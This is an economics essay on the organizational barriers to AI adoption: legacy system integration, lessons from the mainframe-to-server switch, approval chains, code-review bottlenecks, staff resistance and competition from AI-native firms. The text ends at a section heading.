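Suppose an electricity company wants AI to explain to customers why their bills went up. Meter readings sit in one system, payments in another and addresses in a third. Each may use a different customer number, so someone has to match the records. An old program calculates the bills, and the AI has to arrive at the same totals. That program may include a discount added in 1994 for a tariff the company no longer sells. Clerks are allowed to see bills but not bank details, so the AI needs the same limits. Experienced staff may know that meters in one district read too high after a power cut, but nobody has written this down.

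These problems are worse in legacy systems, the older software and equipment that an organization still depends on. Most of the people who wrote the programs have retired, and the documentation has not kept up with decades of changes, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*. Even the code is an incomplete record. When the financial data company Bloomberg set out to update thousands of programs, the code alone did not reveal which version of a programming language ran in practice, or which scripts anyone still used. The team had to work this out from logs of what the computers had run (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*).

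The number of connections between systems, like the number of pairs of departments, can grow much faster than the number of systems. If n systems must all exchange data, they need up to n(n − 1)/2 connections. A call center with 5,000 staff and three systems could need three connections, while a hospital with 1,000 staff and 40 systems could need 780. If each connection took one person five days to build and test, the call center's three would take 15 days and the hospital's 780 would take more than ten years. A shared hub can reduce the number of connections to one per system, but somebody still has to learn how each old system works before connecting it.

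Getting rid of systems also helps. The American bank Citizens Financial moved 700 applications off its own machines in four years and eliminated another 600, according to American Banker's *The Last Mainframe Goes Dark at Citizens Financial*. Cutting 1,300 applications to 700 lowers the number of possible pairs of applications by 71%, from about 844,000 to 245,000.

### Leaving the mainframe

In the late 1980s, networks of smaller computers began to compete with mainframes. Servers stored the data, and staff viewed and edited it on desktop computers, which they found much easier to use. Most large organizations did not switch as quickly as the trade press expected. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied why in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*. They used annual surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989 until the end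 of 1994. They estimated that their sample covered close to 60% of all such sites.

| Stage of the switch | Sites that had reached it by the end of 1994 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a first server-type computer | 7,515 | 60% |
| Added a substantial amount of server capacity | 5,409 | 43% |
| Removed the last mainframe | 1,857 | 15% |

These shares are minimums, because 2,549 sites closed or left the survey before the end. The first row also counts any smaller computer that the computing department ran. When the researchers counted only machines clearly working as servers, 42% of sites had started.

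One popular theory was that the most complicated sites would switch first because they had the most to gain. To test it, the researchers looked at the 30 or so programs that each site had named as its most important in 1989. They took heavy use of database tools and communications software as a sign of complexity, and programs written in-house as a sign of unusual needs. They then estimated how these features affected how long sites took to reach each stage, after allowing for industry and the size of the site's computers.

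Sites with complex systems moved to servers later. At these sites, having 25 percentage points more in-house software (one standard deviation) delayed the first server by 10 to 15%, compared with less than 3% at sites with simple systems. Sites that used computers for scientific calculation, which is seldom tied to office procedures, moved soonest. A site where a quarter of the main programs were scientific started about 13% sooner than a comparable site with none, and more than 25% sooner than the complex business sites.

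Banks, insurers, business service companies, and state and local governments were late to start and finish switching, while oil, chemical and electronics companies were early. Bresnahan and Greenstein put about 45% of sites in the slow group and concluded that those with the most to gain in the long run were the slowest to switch.

### Two explanations that failed

The clearest cause of delay in removing the last mainframe was software that independent firms had written for a single type of mainframe. Many of these firms served small markets and could not afford to rewrite it. Sites that relied heavily on their mainframe maker's software started replacing their mainframes later, but they were not clearly slower to remove the last one. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore rejected the explanation, which many people gave at the time, that suppliers such as IBM had trapped customers with software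 that ran only on the suppliers' machines.

Others blamed computing departments for protecting their own jobs. If that were right, sites with a lot of in-house software should have been slow both to start replacing their mainframes and to finish, since removing the last mainframe threatened those jobs most. These sites were slow only to start, so the researchers rejected this explanation too. They preferred the explanation that staff needed time to rewrite unusual programs, though they called that preference weak.

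They concluded that the delay came from the cost of co-invention, the work users do to invent their own applications and procedures around a technology they have bought. A new reservation system, for example, changes what travel agents do, what managers can see and who may alter a booking. In an earlier paper, *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1994) noted that building a whole new application usually took years, while adding new reports to an existing system took months.

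Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, estimated that for every $1 sellers spend on inventing a technology, buyers spend roughly $3 to $10 on their own technical work. Changing the business then costs 3 to 10 times the combined technical spending, or between $12 and $110. Even at the low end, the seller's $1 is only about 6% of the total. Much of the rest is the unrecorded spending behind the J-curve. Bresnahan thought that early adopters typically took about five years to work out how to use a new technology of this kind, and later ones perhaps another five, building on what the first group had learned.

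A site may keep its old system running until the new one has proved reliable, which can mean paying for hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of duplicate computing for months. Bresnahan and Greenstein report that, after adjusting for other factors, such overlaps became rarer relative to quick switches. In their unadjusted counts, however, overlaps rose from 24% of the switches they could classify in 1988–90 to 50% in 1992–94. The evidence that switching got easier is therefore weaker than their summary suggests.

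### How far the mainframe evidence goes

In comments printed with the study, the economist Kenneth Flamm pointed out that the researchers had no direct measure of complexity or of the cost of adjusting, only the types of software at each site. Another economist, David Brownstone, noted that they had no data on prices. Firms that expected cheaper equipment and better tools had a good reason to wait, whatever their co-invention costs. Falling prices alone would not explain why complex sites waited longer than simple ones, but complex sites may have had more to gain from better tools.

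The study also cannot show that small firms were faster, because every site in it was large enough to own a mainframe, and it excluded newer organizations that had bought servers from the start. Among the large sites, it found no clear effect of size, measured by the number and power of a site's mainframes. It found that complexity slows large users, so a large organization with simple computing may face little delay.

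### What firms report about AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with ten or more staff that considered AI but did not adopt it what stopped them. In 2025, 70.3% named a lack of relevant skills, 53.6% legal uncertainty, 52.7% privacy and 38.4% cost, according to the website AI World. Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, BCCI, points out that only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI and decided against it, so those that named a lack of skills make up just 7.76% of all firms.

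Old systems are a common obstacle for the small group of firms that considered AI and declined. Euronews (2026) reports that among all firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% cited a lack of expertise, 6.4% cited technical problems such as incompatibility with existing systems, and 5.7% cited cost. About 70% of rejecting firms cite a lack of skills, and this share is nearly the same at every firm size. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of medium-sized firms had considered AI and declined, and that roughly two in five of those cited incompatible systems or a similar technical problem.

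A study of euro-area firms found a similar ranking of barriers, with skills first, then privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Smaller firms were more likely to call AI irrelevant to their work, and a firm that never considers AI won't find out whether its old software would be an obstacle.

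These surveys probably understate integration cost in large firms, because they put the question only to firms that use little or no AI. A large insurer whose marketing team has a chatbot counts as an adopter, so Eurostat does not ask what stopped it from connecting the chatbot to its claims records.

### A large bank connects a chatbot

JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, shows that access to a model and access to data can progress at very different rates. According to the case study *JPMorganChase Leadership in the Age of GenAI* (2025), the bank first blocked ChatGPT to protect its data. By early 2024 it was providing language models through large cloud companies under its own security rules, and that summer it released its own assistant, LLM Suite. JPMorganChase says that 200,000 employees had joined within eight months, and according to the case study, half of them used it several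 times a day. VentureBeat later reported that more than 60% of employees were using it.

This is much deeper use than at the typical large buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise, and records of ChatGPT workspaces would probably miss it. Size did not slow the spread of a general assistant once the bank had decided how to protect its data. Connecting the assistant to the bank's databases and applications was critical to developing it, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. But the published figures, most of which come from the bank, cover the number of users and not the number of connected systems. They also leave out how much of the bank's data the assistant can reach and what each connection cost.

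### Whether AI makes migration cheaper

If AI can read and rewrite old software, that software might become much less of an obstacle to adopting AI. Two companies have measured AI's performance on ordinary software maintenance, which is easier than replacing a core banking system but involves many of the same steps.

At Google, some identifiers, such as the number that marks each item in a database, could go no higher than 2,147,483,647, and growing services risked running out of numbers. Changing one of the identifiers by hand had taken about two years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that three developers then changed 39 of them in twelve months with the help of a language model. The model wrote 36% of the 595 resulting code changes alone and 38% with later human edits, and people wrote the rest.

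The developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took. They did not time the work, and they had helped improve the system, so the estimate may be too high. The system did not help put changes into live use. Only two of the 39 migrations were large enough to need a slow, supervised rollout, but those two made up half of all the editing.

Bloomberg's results show more clearly what happens when changes need approval from many teams. In early 2026, a central team used Anthropic's Claude models to generate 2,333 proposed updates to other teams' code, and each team decided whether to accept the updates to its own code. Corchero and colleagues checked the outcomes at the end of June, when every proposal was at least two months old.

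| Outcome of the proposed changes | C++ programs (2,039) | Python programs (294) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The C++ programs were similar, and the team could build and test each one before asking its owners to accept a change. The Python programs fell into 18 categories, and their owners often could not tell whether a change worked until they had put it into use. The comparison is imperfect because the C++ campaign also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to help reviewers. Still, it agrees with the mainframe evidence that unusual systems are harder to change.

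The benefit was larger than the low acceptance rates suggest. In 34 of the 51 Python code collections whose owners had rejected a change, the owners later made the update themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the AI's work. The updates were also low-priority jobs with no deadline. The people who built the system estimated that each update would have taken one or two days by hand, so the 729 accepted changes replaced roughly 730 to 1,460 days of work. That estimate does not subtract the time owners spent checking the changes.

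The time needed to check new code limits how much AI can save. If a migration takes two days to write and one to review, test and install, an AI that writes the code instantly cuts the total by two-thirds. If the system is so tangled that checking takes four days, the same AI saves only a third. Better models will help most if they also take over some of the testing. On this arithmetic, AI should lower costs most in organizations whose software is uniform and well tested, and least in those with the most unusual old systems.

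Core business systems are a harder case. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test, and Its Newest Models Mostly Pass* that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own tests on COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and governments still use. Smith thinks the real test is whether the new system keeps the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and live behavior. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes moving 40,000 lines of an energy company's simulator from Fortran to C++. The old program had no tests or central documentation, so Mistral had to produce both.

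Claims about whole mainframe projects vary widely, and most come from interested parties. According to AWS's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, the payments company Fiserv finished a project in 17 months that would otherwise have taken at least 29. The consultancy Gartner predicts that more than 70% of the mainframe replacements begun in 2026 will fall short of their intended benefits because companies overestimate AI tools (Davison, 2026, *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). *CoSTAR* (2026), a study of how to summarize COBOL code, reports that a plan to move the US Social Security Administration off COBOL within months failed after nearly a year.

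An organization may be able to use AI with its old system instead of replacing it. IBM, which sells mainframes and so has an interest in customers keeping them, argues for updating the 20% of the code that matters most and giving other software better access to the rest. A bank that only wants an assistant to look up balances could build one secure connection and leave the program that calculates them unchanged. For uses like this, adopting AI will probably take less time than the mainframe switch suggests. The switch is a better guide when AI is meant to change the procedure itself, because someone then has to find the old rules and decide which to keep.

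## Approvals, reviews and staff incentives

Even when AI can write the code, people still have to approve the project, check the result and want it to succeed. A project can stall because any one of several people can block it, because AI produces work faster than reviewers can check it, or because staff who would lose from a new tool discourage their managers from using it. Approval chains probably lengthen as organizations grow, but overloaded reviewers and unwilling staff hold back small organizations too. Little of the evidence directly compares organizations of different sizes.

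### Good and bad projects in an approval chain

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how an organization's structure affects the mistakes it makes when reviewers sometimes reject good projects and approve bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the idea to any number of reviewers. If each of n reviewers independently approves a good project with probability p, and any of them can stop it, the project passes with probability p^n. The same formula holds for bad projects, with a lower p.

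Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and a good project earns $1 million. The last two columns of the table give the average result of proposing one good project and one bad one.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Result if a bad project loses $1m | Result if a bad project loses $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | $0.50m | −$5.20m |
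| 2 | 64% | 9% | $0.55m | −$1.16m |
| 3 | 51% | 2.7% | $0.49m | −$0.03m |
| 4 | 41% | 0.8% | $0.40m | $0.25m |
| 5 | 33% | 0.24% | $0.33m | $0.28m |
| 6 | 26% | 0.07% | $0.26m | $0.25m |

Five reviewers reject two-thirds of the good projects but let through only about one bad project in 400. If a bad project loses $1 million, the firm does best with two reviewers. If it loses $20 million, the firm does best with five and loses money with fewer than four. Requiring many reviewers is therefore wasteful for an assistant that drafts emails but may be sensible for software that approves loans. A mistake can also cost a large organization more because it affects more customers, so some of what outsiders call inertia is probably reasonable caution.

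The best number of reviewers falls as proposals improve. In the $20 million example, it would fall from five to three if 90% of proposals were good instead of 50%. Better models have probably raised the share of AI proposals worth approving, so a firm that still uses the approval chain it set up in 2023 may be rejecting too many.

Reviewers can also work at the same time. If each of the five takes three weeks, a project they all approve then waits three weeks instead of 15. This takes more work, because reviewers examine projects that a colleague would already have rejected. With equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the example requires five reviews per project instead of an average of 2.4. A five-person committee that decides by majority would approve 94% of the good projects and 16% of the bad ones, but few companies would let other departments outvote the lawyers on a legal question.

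The model also suggests why new uses of AI might appear first among small firms, even if their managers have no better judgment than anyone else. Sah and Stiglitz call a system in which any one decision-maker can go ahead a polyarchy. If five start-ups each have one founder who decides alone, the chance that at least one adopts a good idea is 99.97%, compared with 33% for a large firm with a five-person approval chain. The chance that at least one adopts a bad idea is 83%, so start-ups as a group also make many more mistakes.

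People revise rejected projects and submit them again, so real chains block fewer projects than in the model. If every attempt had the same 33% chance of approval, a good project would need about three attempts, and the chain would mostly delay it rather than stop it. Reviewers' decisions are not independent either. A lawyer may approve something too easily on the assumption that the security team will catch any problem, which makes a long chain less protective than it looks.

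### How long purchases take

Vendor surveys suggest that buying AI takes months in many companies. Levelpath, which sells purchasing software, found in *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy* that the most common time was 16 to 20 weeks, which a quarter of buyers reported. Seven or more people took part in 58% of AI purchases, compared with 43% of ordinary software purchases, and 11 or more took part in 28% of AI purchases. In groups that large, even lenient reviewers can stop many projects. If 11 people could each block a purchase and each independently approved 95% of good ones, only 57% would get through. In practice, many of those people probably advise without a veto.

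Levelpath's buyers named security reviews most often as a cause of delay (58%), followed by evaluating the seller (57%) and negotiating the contract (52%). The research firm EMA surveyed 152 technology and security leaders in April 2026 for *The State of AI Friction*. About 83% said that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, and most of those delays lasted a month or longer. More than 80% had at least occasionally deployed AI agents with reduced abilities because of security concerns, so a company can finish its approvals and still get a weaker tool than it set out to buy.

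Some organizations stop buying AI until they have written rules for it. In a May 2025 poll of universities by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, one respondent said purchasing was on hold until a new AI policy was ready. Among institutions with special procedures for buying AI, only 36% reviewed products again after purchase to account for new functions. Since AI products change every few months, a university may spend a long time reviewing a product and then use a rather different one.

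These headline figures aren't broken down by organization size, so they can't show whether a company of 50,000 waits longer than one of 500. The British data showed no clear effect on AI use from requiring head office's permission for small purchases. A small firm may also have no security review, which would let it adopt AI faster but not more safely.

Delay costs a large firm more than a small one. If a tool is worth $1,000 a year to each of 50,000 employees, and all of them would start using it as soon as it was approved, a 20-week wait costs about $19 million. The same wait would cost a firm of 50 people about $19,000. Large firms therefore have the most to gain from running their reviews in parallel, since the extra hours for lawyers and security staff would cost far less than $19 million.

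Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) examined 51 cases of AI use in enterprises and found that the same technology, put to the same use, took weeks in some organizations and years in others. They attributed the difference entirely to the organizations, including their processes and leadership, rather than to the AI model. Fifty-one cases are too few to show how common long delays are, and interviews about past projects can't rule out the model as a cause. Still, the wide range suggests that long approvals are partly a choice.

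### When AI writes code faster than people can check it

A faster tool speeds up only the stage in which people use it. Suppose a software project takes 100 days from start to release, and 30 of those days go to writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 73 days, so the whole process is 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast.

That calculation assumes reviews take no longer than before, which is optimistic if there is more to review. In the simplest model of a queue, a code change spends an average of 1/(c − a) days with the reviewers, where c is the number of changes they can check per day and a is the number that arrive. If they can check 10 and 5 arrive, each change takes a fifth of a day. An 80% increase in code, to 9 changes a day, would make each one take a full day, five times as long. If 10 arrive, the queue keeps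 growing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company under this kind of pressure. The company had several hundred engineers and did not limit their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can check, and merging it means accepting it. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

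The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though output did not approach double until the tenth month. Total pull requests tripled, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

The company kept up mainly by shifting reviews to AI tools. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still received an approval without comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same author in the same month.

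The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't rule out faults that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. They cautiously estimate that AI had raised output per developer to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers at the same time, and the data are not enough to determine how much of that rise AI caused. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

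One comparison inside the company supports the argument about old systems. After developers started using AI, their output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise was too small to rule out chance. Both groups had the same managers, budgets and review rules. The newer repositories also used more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

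### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a bottleneck on a larger scale. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used earlier developers because many of today's apparent non-users probably use AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

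| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where θ is the weight of the previous stage's output and ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much raises it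 by 26%, and any code beyond that adds almost nothing.

Newer coding tools have raised releases more than older ones, but a smaller share of the gain in coding reaches a release. Automatic completion alone raised commits by 36% and releases by about 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. In the model, a tool raises final output more if it also does some of the later work, as agents do when they prepare whole pull requests.

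Developers may adopt AI just as they are becoming busier, so the researchers matched them on the previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Even so, releases may lag for reasons other than slow checking. Across four large software marketplaces, the number of new applications rose, though barely in one, but total use of new applications did not. Some of the extra code may have no customers. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where approval chains matter most.

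Neither study shows whether larger firms have a worse bottleneck. The wait for review depends on how much work each reviewer receives, and a company with ten times as many programmers usually has about ten times as many reviewers. Many GitHub projects have only one or two contributors and no approval chain, so human checking and judgment seem to limit output in small groups too. The number of teams that have to check the same change does grow with size. When Bloomberg's central team sent AI-written updates to other teams, more than half of the updates were still waiting for a decision at least two months later.

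Reviewers are also using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that they then checked, while 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. Interviews suggested that teams had turned to AI review because the number of pull requests was growing. The respondents may not be typical, since only 1% had no experience of AI in reviews. If reviewing code becomes as fast as writing it, the delay will move to whatever people still have to decide, such as what to build.

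### A better cutting tool that workers did not want

A useful technology can fail even when approvals are quick and reviewers have time, because the people who would use it lose from it. The best evidence comes from Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million soccer balls a year. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a metal die that let workers cut at least 272 pentagons from a sheet of artificial leather instead of about 250. It lowered the typical firm's total costs by nearly 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%, and the die and related changes paid for themselves in 43 days.

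In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked 18 firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

The cutters had good reason to refuse. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece, and the die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. If pentagons take up a third of a cutter's time and the new die doubles the time they take, which the researchers consider a pessimistic assumption, the same output takes a third longer. The pay is the same, so hourly earnings fall by a quarter. Cutters' wages were less than 0.5% of a typical firm's costs. The owner could have made up the lost earnings in full for about 0.15% of costs and still kept most of the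 saving, but most owners left the pay system as it was.

Cutters also knew more about the die than owners did. One told the researchers privately that it gave him 10 to 12 extra pieces per sheet, then told his employer that he got "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, saw him get 275 pieces, and later adopted the die.

In September 2013, the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. At each firm in one group, they offered a cutter and a printer about a month's pay each ($150 and $120) for showing the owner that they could use the new die. Of the 13 firms in that group that had not yet adopted the die, five did so within six months. The other group received only a reminder of the die's benefits, and none of its 13 non-adopters adopted it.

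If the bonus had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the bonus group only about 2% of the time. But the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the bonus, because the researchers also explained the pay problem to the owners in that group.

Atkin and colleagues found no reliable link between a firm's size and its use of the die, but only six firms had adopted it by August 2013, so a link would have been hard to detect. The typical firm had only about 25 employees, so staff can mislead even an owner who works in the same building. The heaviest user, one of the largest firms in the city, had not received a free die and bought 40. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so they did not lose money by working more slowly. In a much larger company, senior managers learn about a tool from reports that pass through several levels, which gives more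 people a chance to slant them. That would make the problem worse, but the experiment could not test it.

### Staff and managers who resist AI

AI can create a similar conflict. An accountant who finds that a chatbot does Monday's reconciliation in ten minutes may get more work if she tells her manager, so she has a reason to keep quiet. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns less from a contract that takes half as long, unless the firm changes how it charges. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers in Sialkot, told Columbia Business School that such conflicts are common, and that workers may need a share of the benefits before they tell owners the truth about a new technology.

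Recent evidence that staff resist AI is much weaker than the evidence from Sialkot. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that Anthropic described "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to go public. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, and it is more comfortable to blame slow sales on resistance than on a product that customers do not need. Jeff Christian, who runs a recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their senior executives because the executives could not adapt to AI. Recruiters profit from such replacements, so the figure may not be typical.

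In the software company that He and colleagues studied, few people refused outright to use AI, and only 36 developers still worked without it after February 2026. Managers' code output rose by about 86% after they started using AI, more than any other group's. This does not fit well with the idea that middle management is the main obstacle. However, the estimate covers only 42 managers, and many of them had written little code before, which made a large percentage gain easier.

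Staff might instead resist by using AI only lightly. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do, and light users may work on code that AI handles badly. Chatterji and colleagues found that among ChatGPT Enterprise customers, marketing staff sent more messages than executives. This could equally be because executives are reluctant to use AI or because they spend most of their time in meetings.

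Pressure from management can also backfire. He and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said their employers raised expectations without giving them time to learn the tools, which undermined the gains the employers wanted. A manager may see workers in that position as resistant when they mostly lack time to learn.

### Whether competition shortens procedures

A firm that loses customers to faster rivals has a strong reason to cut its delays, so today's approval times may be a poor guide to those of 2028. Sah and Stiglitz's model allows for this, since a project can lose value while it waits if a competitor acts first, which makes a long sequence of reviews more expensive.

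The software company is the clearest example of procedures changing under pressure. Within ten months of setting a public target, it had moved much of its review to AI tools and begun approving some changes automatically. However, the target came from its own management, and the study did not measure competition. The company was also close to an ideal case, according to He and colleagues, because it was keen on AI and had generous budgets and much new code. Other technology companies have also pressed their staff to use AI tools. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt them.

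Outside software, the evidence points the other way. Fortune (2026) surveyed AI buyers and reported that the buying process had changed little in the last few decades. Buyers still wanted to see a product work on their own messy data, and they tolerated almost no errors in finance, legal work and compliance. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies afraid of liability were "just stopping the activity." Banks, for example, worried about having to pay if an agent bought something a customer did not want.

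The soccer-ball makers in Sialkot exported almost everything they made, to markets the researchers considered quite competitive, yet most did not use a free tool that would have raised their profits by about a tenth. Competition gives owners a reason to change, but cutters can still mislead them by misreporting the results.

Firms seem most willing to shorten a procedure when they can easily reverse a mistake. A programmer can often undo a bad change in minutes, which may be why a software company could hand much of its checking to machines. A bank cannot easily recover money sent to the wrong account or take back a leaked client file. Competition will therefore probably shorten approvals for code and advertising copy years before it shortens them for payments.

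## New firms built around AI

An economy can absorb AI even if established firms never change how they work, because new firms can take their customers. An AI-native firm, one founded with AI built into how its work is organized, has no old systems to connect or long-standing procedures to undo. New firms captured most of the stock-market gains of the computer age, but that took more than a decade. AI-native firms are now winning software sales quickly, often by selling to established firms rather than replacing them. In most other industries, replacement would probably take ten years or more, so it matters most where established firms are very slow to absorb AI.

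### Profits an incumbent would lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a secure monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than a firm with no existing profits. Suppose an incumbent earns $60 million a year, and a new technology would let whoever controls the market earn $100 million. The incumbent gains $40 million by switching, while an entrant that takes the whole market gains $100 million. If the technology costs the equivalent of $70 million a year to develop, only the entrant will invest. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the incumbent's new profit only replaces what it already earned.

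Suppose a company sells customer-service software for $100 a month per human agent. If it adds an AI that handles half the calls, its customers may pay for only half as many agents. A start-up that charges for each call resolved doesn't risk losing revenue this way.

The effect assumes that the incumbent can keep its $60 million by doing nothing. If an entrant would otherwise take the whole market, doing nothing earns the incumbent zero, so it has the same $100 million to gain as the entrant. The incumbent has more to gain if entry would leave the two firms competing and earning $35 million each. The entrant would then gain $35 million by coming in, while the incumbent would gain $65 million by moving first and keeping the market to itself. In a model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a firm that sells both the old product and the new one also has more to gain than a challenger selling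 only the new one, provided the new one is better.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated the balance of these forces among hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had strong reasons to innovate before entrants did, and innovation cost them substantially less. They still innovated less than entrants, and their reluctance to undercut their own older drives explained at least 57% of the gap. The figure depends on Igami's model of how the firms competed, but it suggests that a threat from entrants does not cancel the replacement effect.

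### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Incumbents can also invest heavily and fail. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon wafers. They collected costs and sales for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technology hardly changed, but the way the parts worked together changed four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Perkin-Elmer took 78% of the sales of one generation of aligners and 10% of the next. GCA led that next generation with 55% but took 12% of the following one, which Nikon led with 70%.

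Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, firms stop questioning how the components fit together, and their architectural knowledge becomes part of their routines, such as which engineers talk to each other and what they check when something goes wrong.

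Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. That year Kasper introduced a machine that could also hold the mask a tiny distance from the wafer. The mechanism that set the gap had to stay accurate while the light was on, but Kasper only slightly modified its old one. When customers complained, Kasper mostly blamed their processing errors, which had been the main source of trouble with its earlier machines. Its engineers examined a much better machine from Canon and pronounced it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

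Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several changes of top management, so outdated knowledge was only one cause. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several such cases, which makes it a poor guide to how often incumbents fail. Two of the winners, Canon and Nikon, were established camera makers that entered from another market.

An insurer could add AI to each step of its claims process, making it faster to read the form, check the policy and approve the payment. But the claim would still pass between three departments, and managers would judge the AI by how well it did each existing step. A new insurer could have one system do all three steps and ask people to check only unusual claims. Nobody has tested whether this happens, though older American factories did lose more productivity than young ones when they used AI.

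A serious rival weakens the replacement effect by giving an incumbent a reason to invest. But more investment would not have helped Kasper unless its engineers had also understood what was new about Canon's machine.

### New firms and the computer

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, try to explain why American share prices fell sharply in the early 1970s and stayed low until the early 1980s. They argue that investors saw information technology coming and expected the companies then listed to handle it badly. The firms that would handle it better were still private or did not yet exist, so share prices could not reflect their value until they listed, mostly after the mid-1980s.

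Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the market's total value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, then rose to 132% by 1996. Companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Companies listed before 1935 had been losing about 2.2% of their share of the market's value each year, and after 1974 they lost 3.4% a year. Their share would halve in about 31 years at the earlier rate and 20 at the later one, so even a major technology displaced old companies slowly.

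The sharp rise in oil prices in 1973 is the obvious rival explanation. Hobijn and Jovanovic reject it because shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others, while shares in industries that relied heavily on information technology fell most. A larger problem is that share prices measure expected profits, not the use of computers. A bank that computerizes thoroughly and passes the savings to its customers has absorbed the technology without becoming more valuable. There is good evidence that new firms captured most of the increase in market value, but it does not show that they accounted for most of the absorption of the technology.

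Large companies also recovered. From 1974 to 1982, an index of small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 index of large ones by a factor of nearly four, but by 1990 the ratio between the two indexes was back at its 1968 level. Jovanovic attributes the recovery to the threat of takeover and better incentives for managers, and points out that many of the giants, such as Microsoft and Dell, were new companies.

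### Incumbents that buy, copy or outspend entrants

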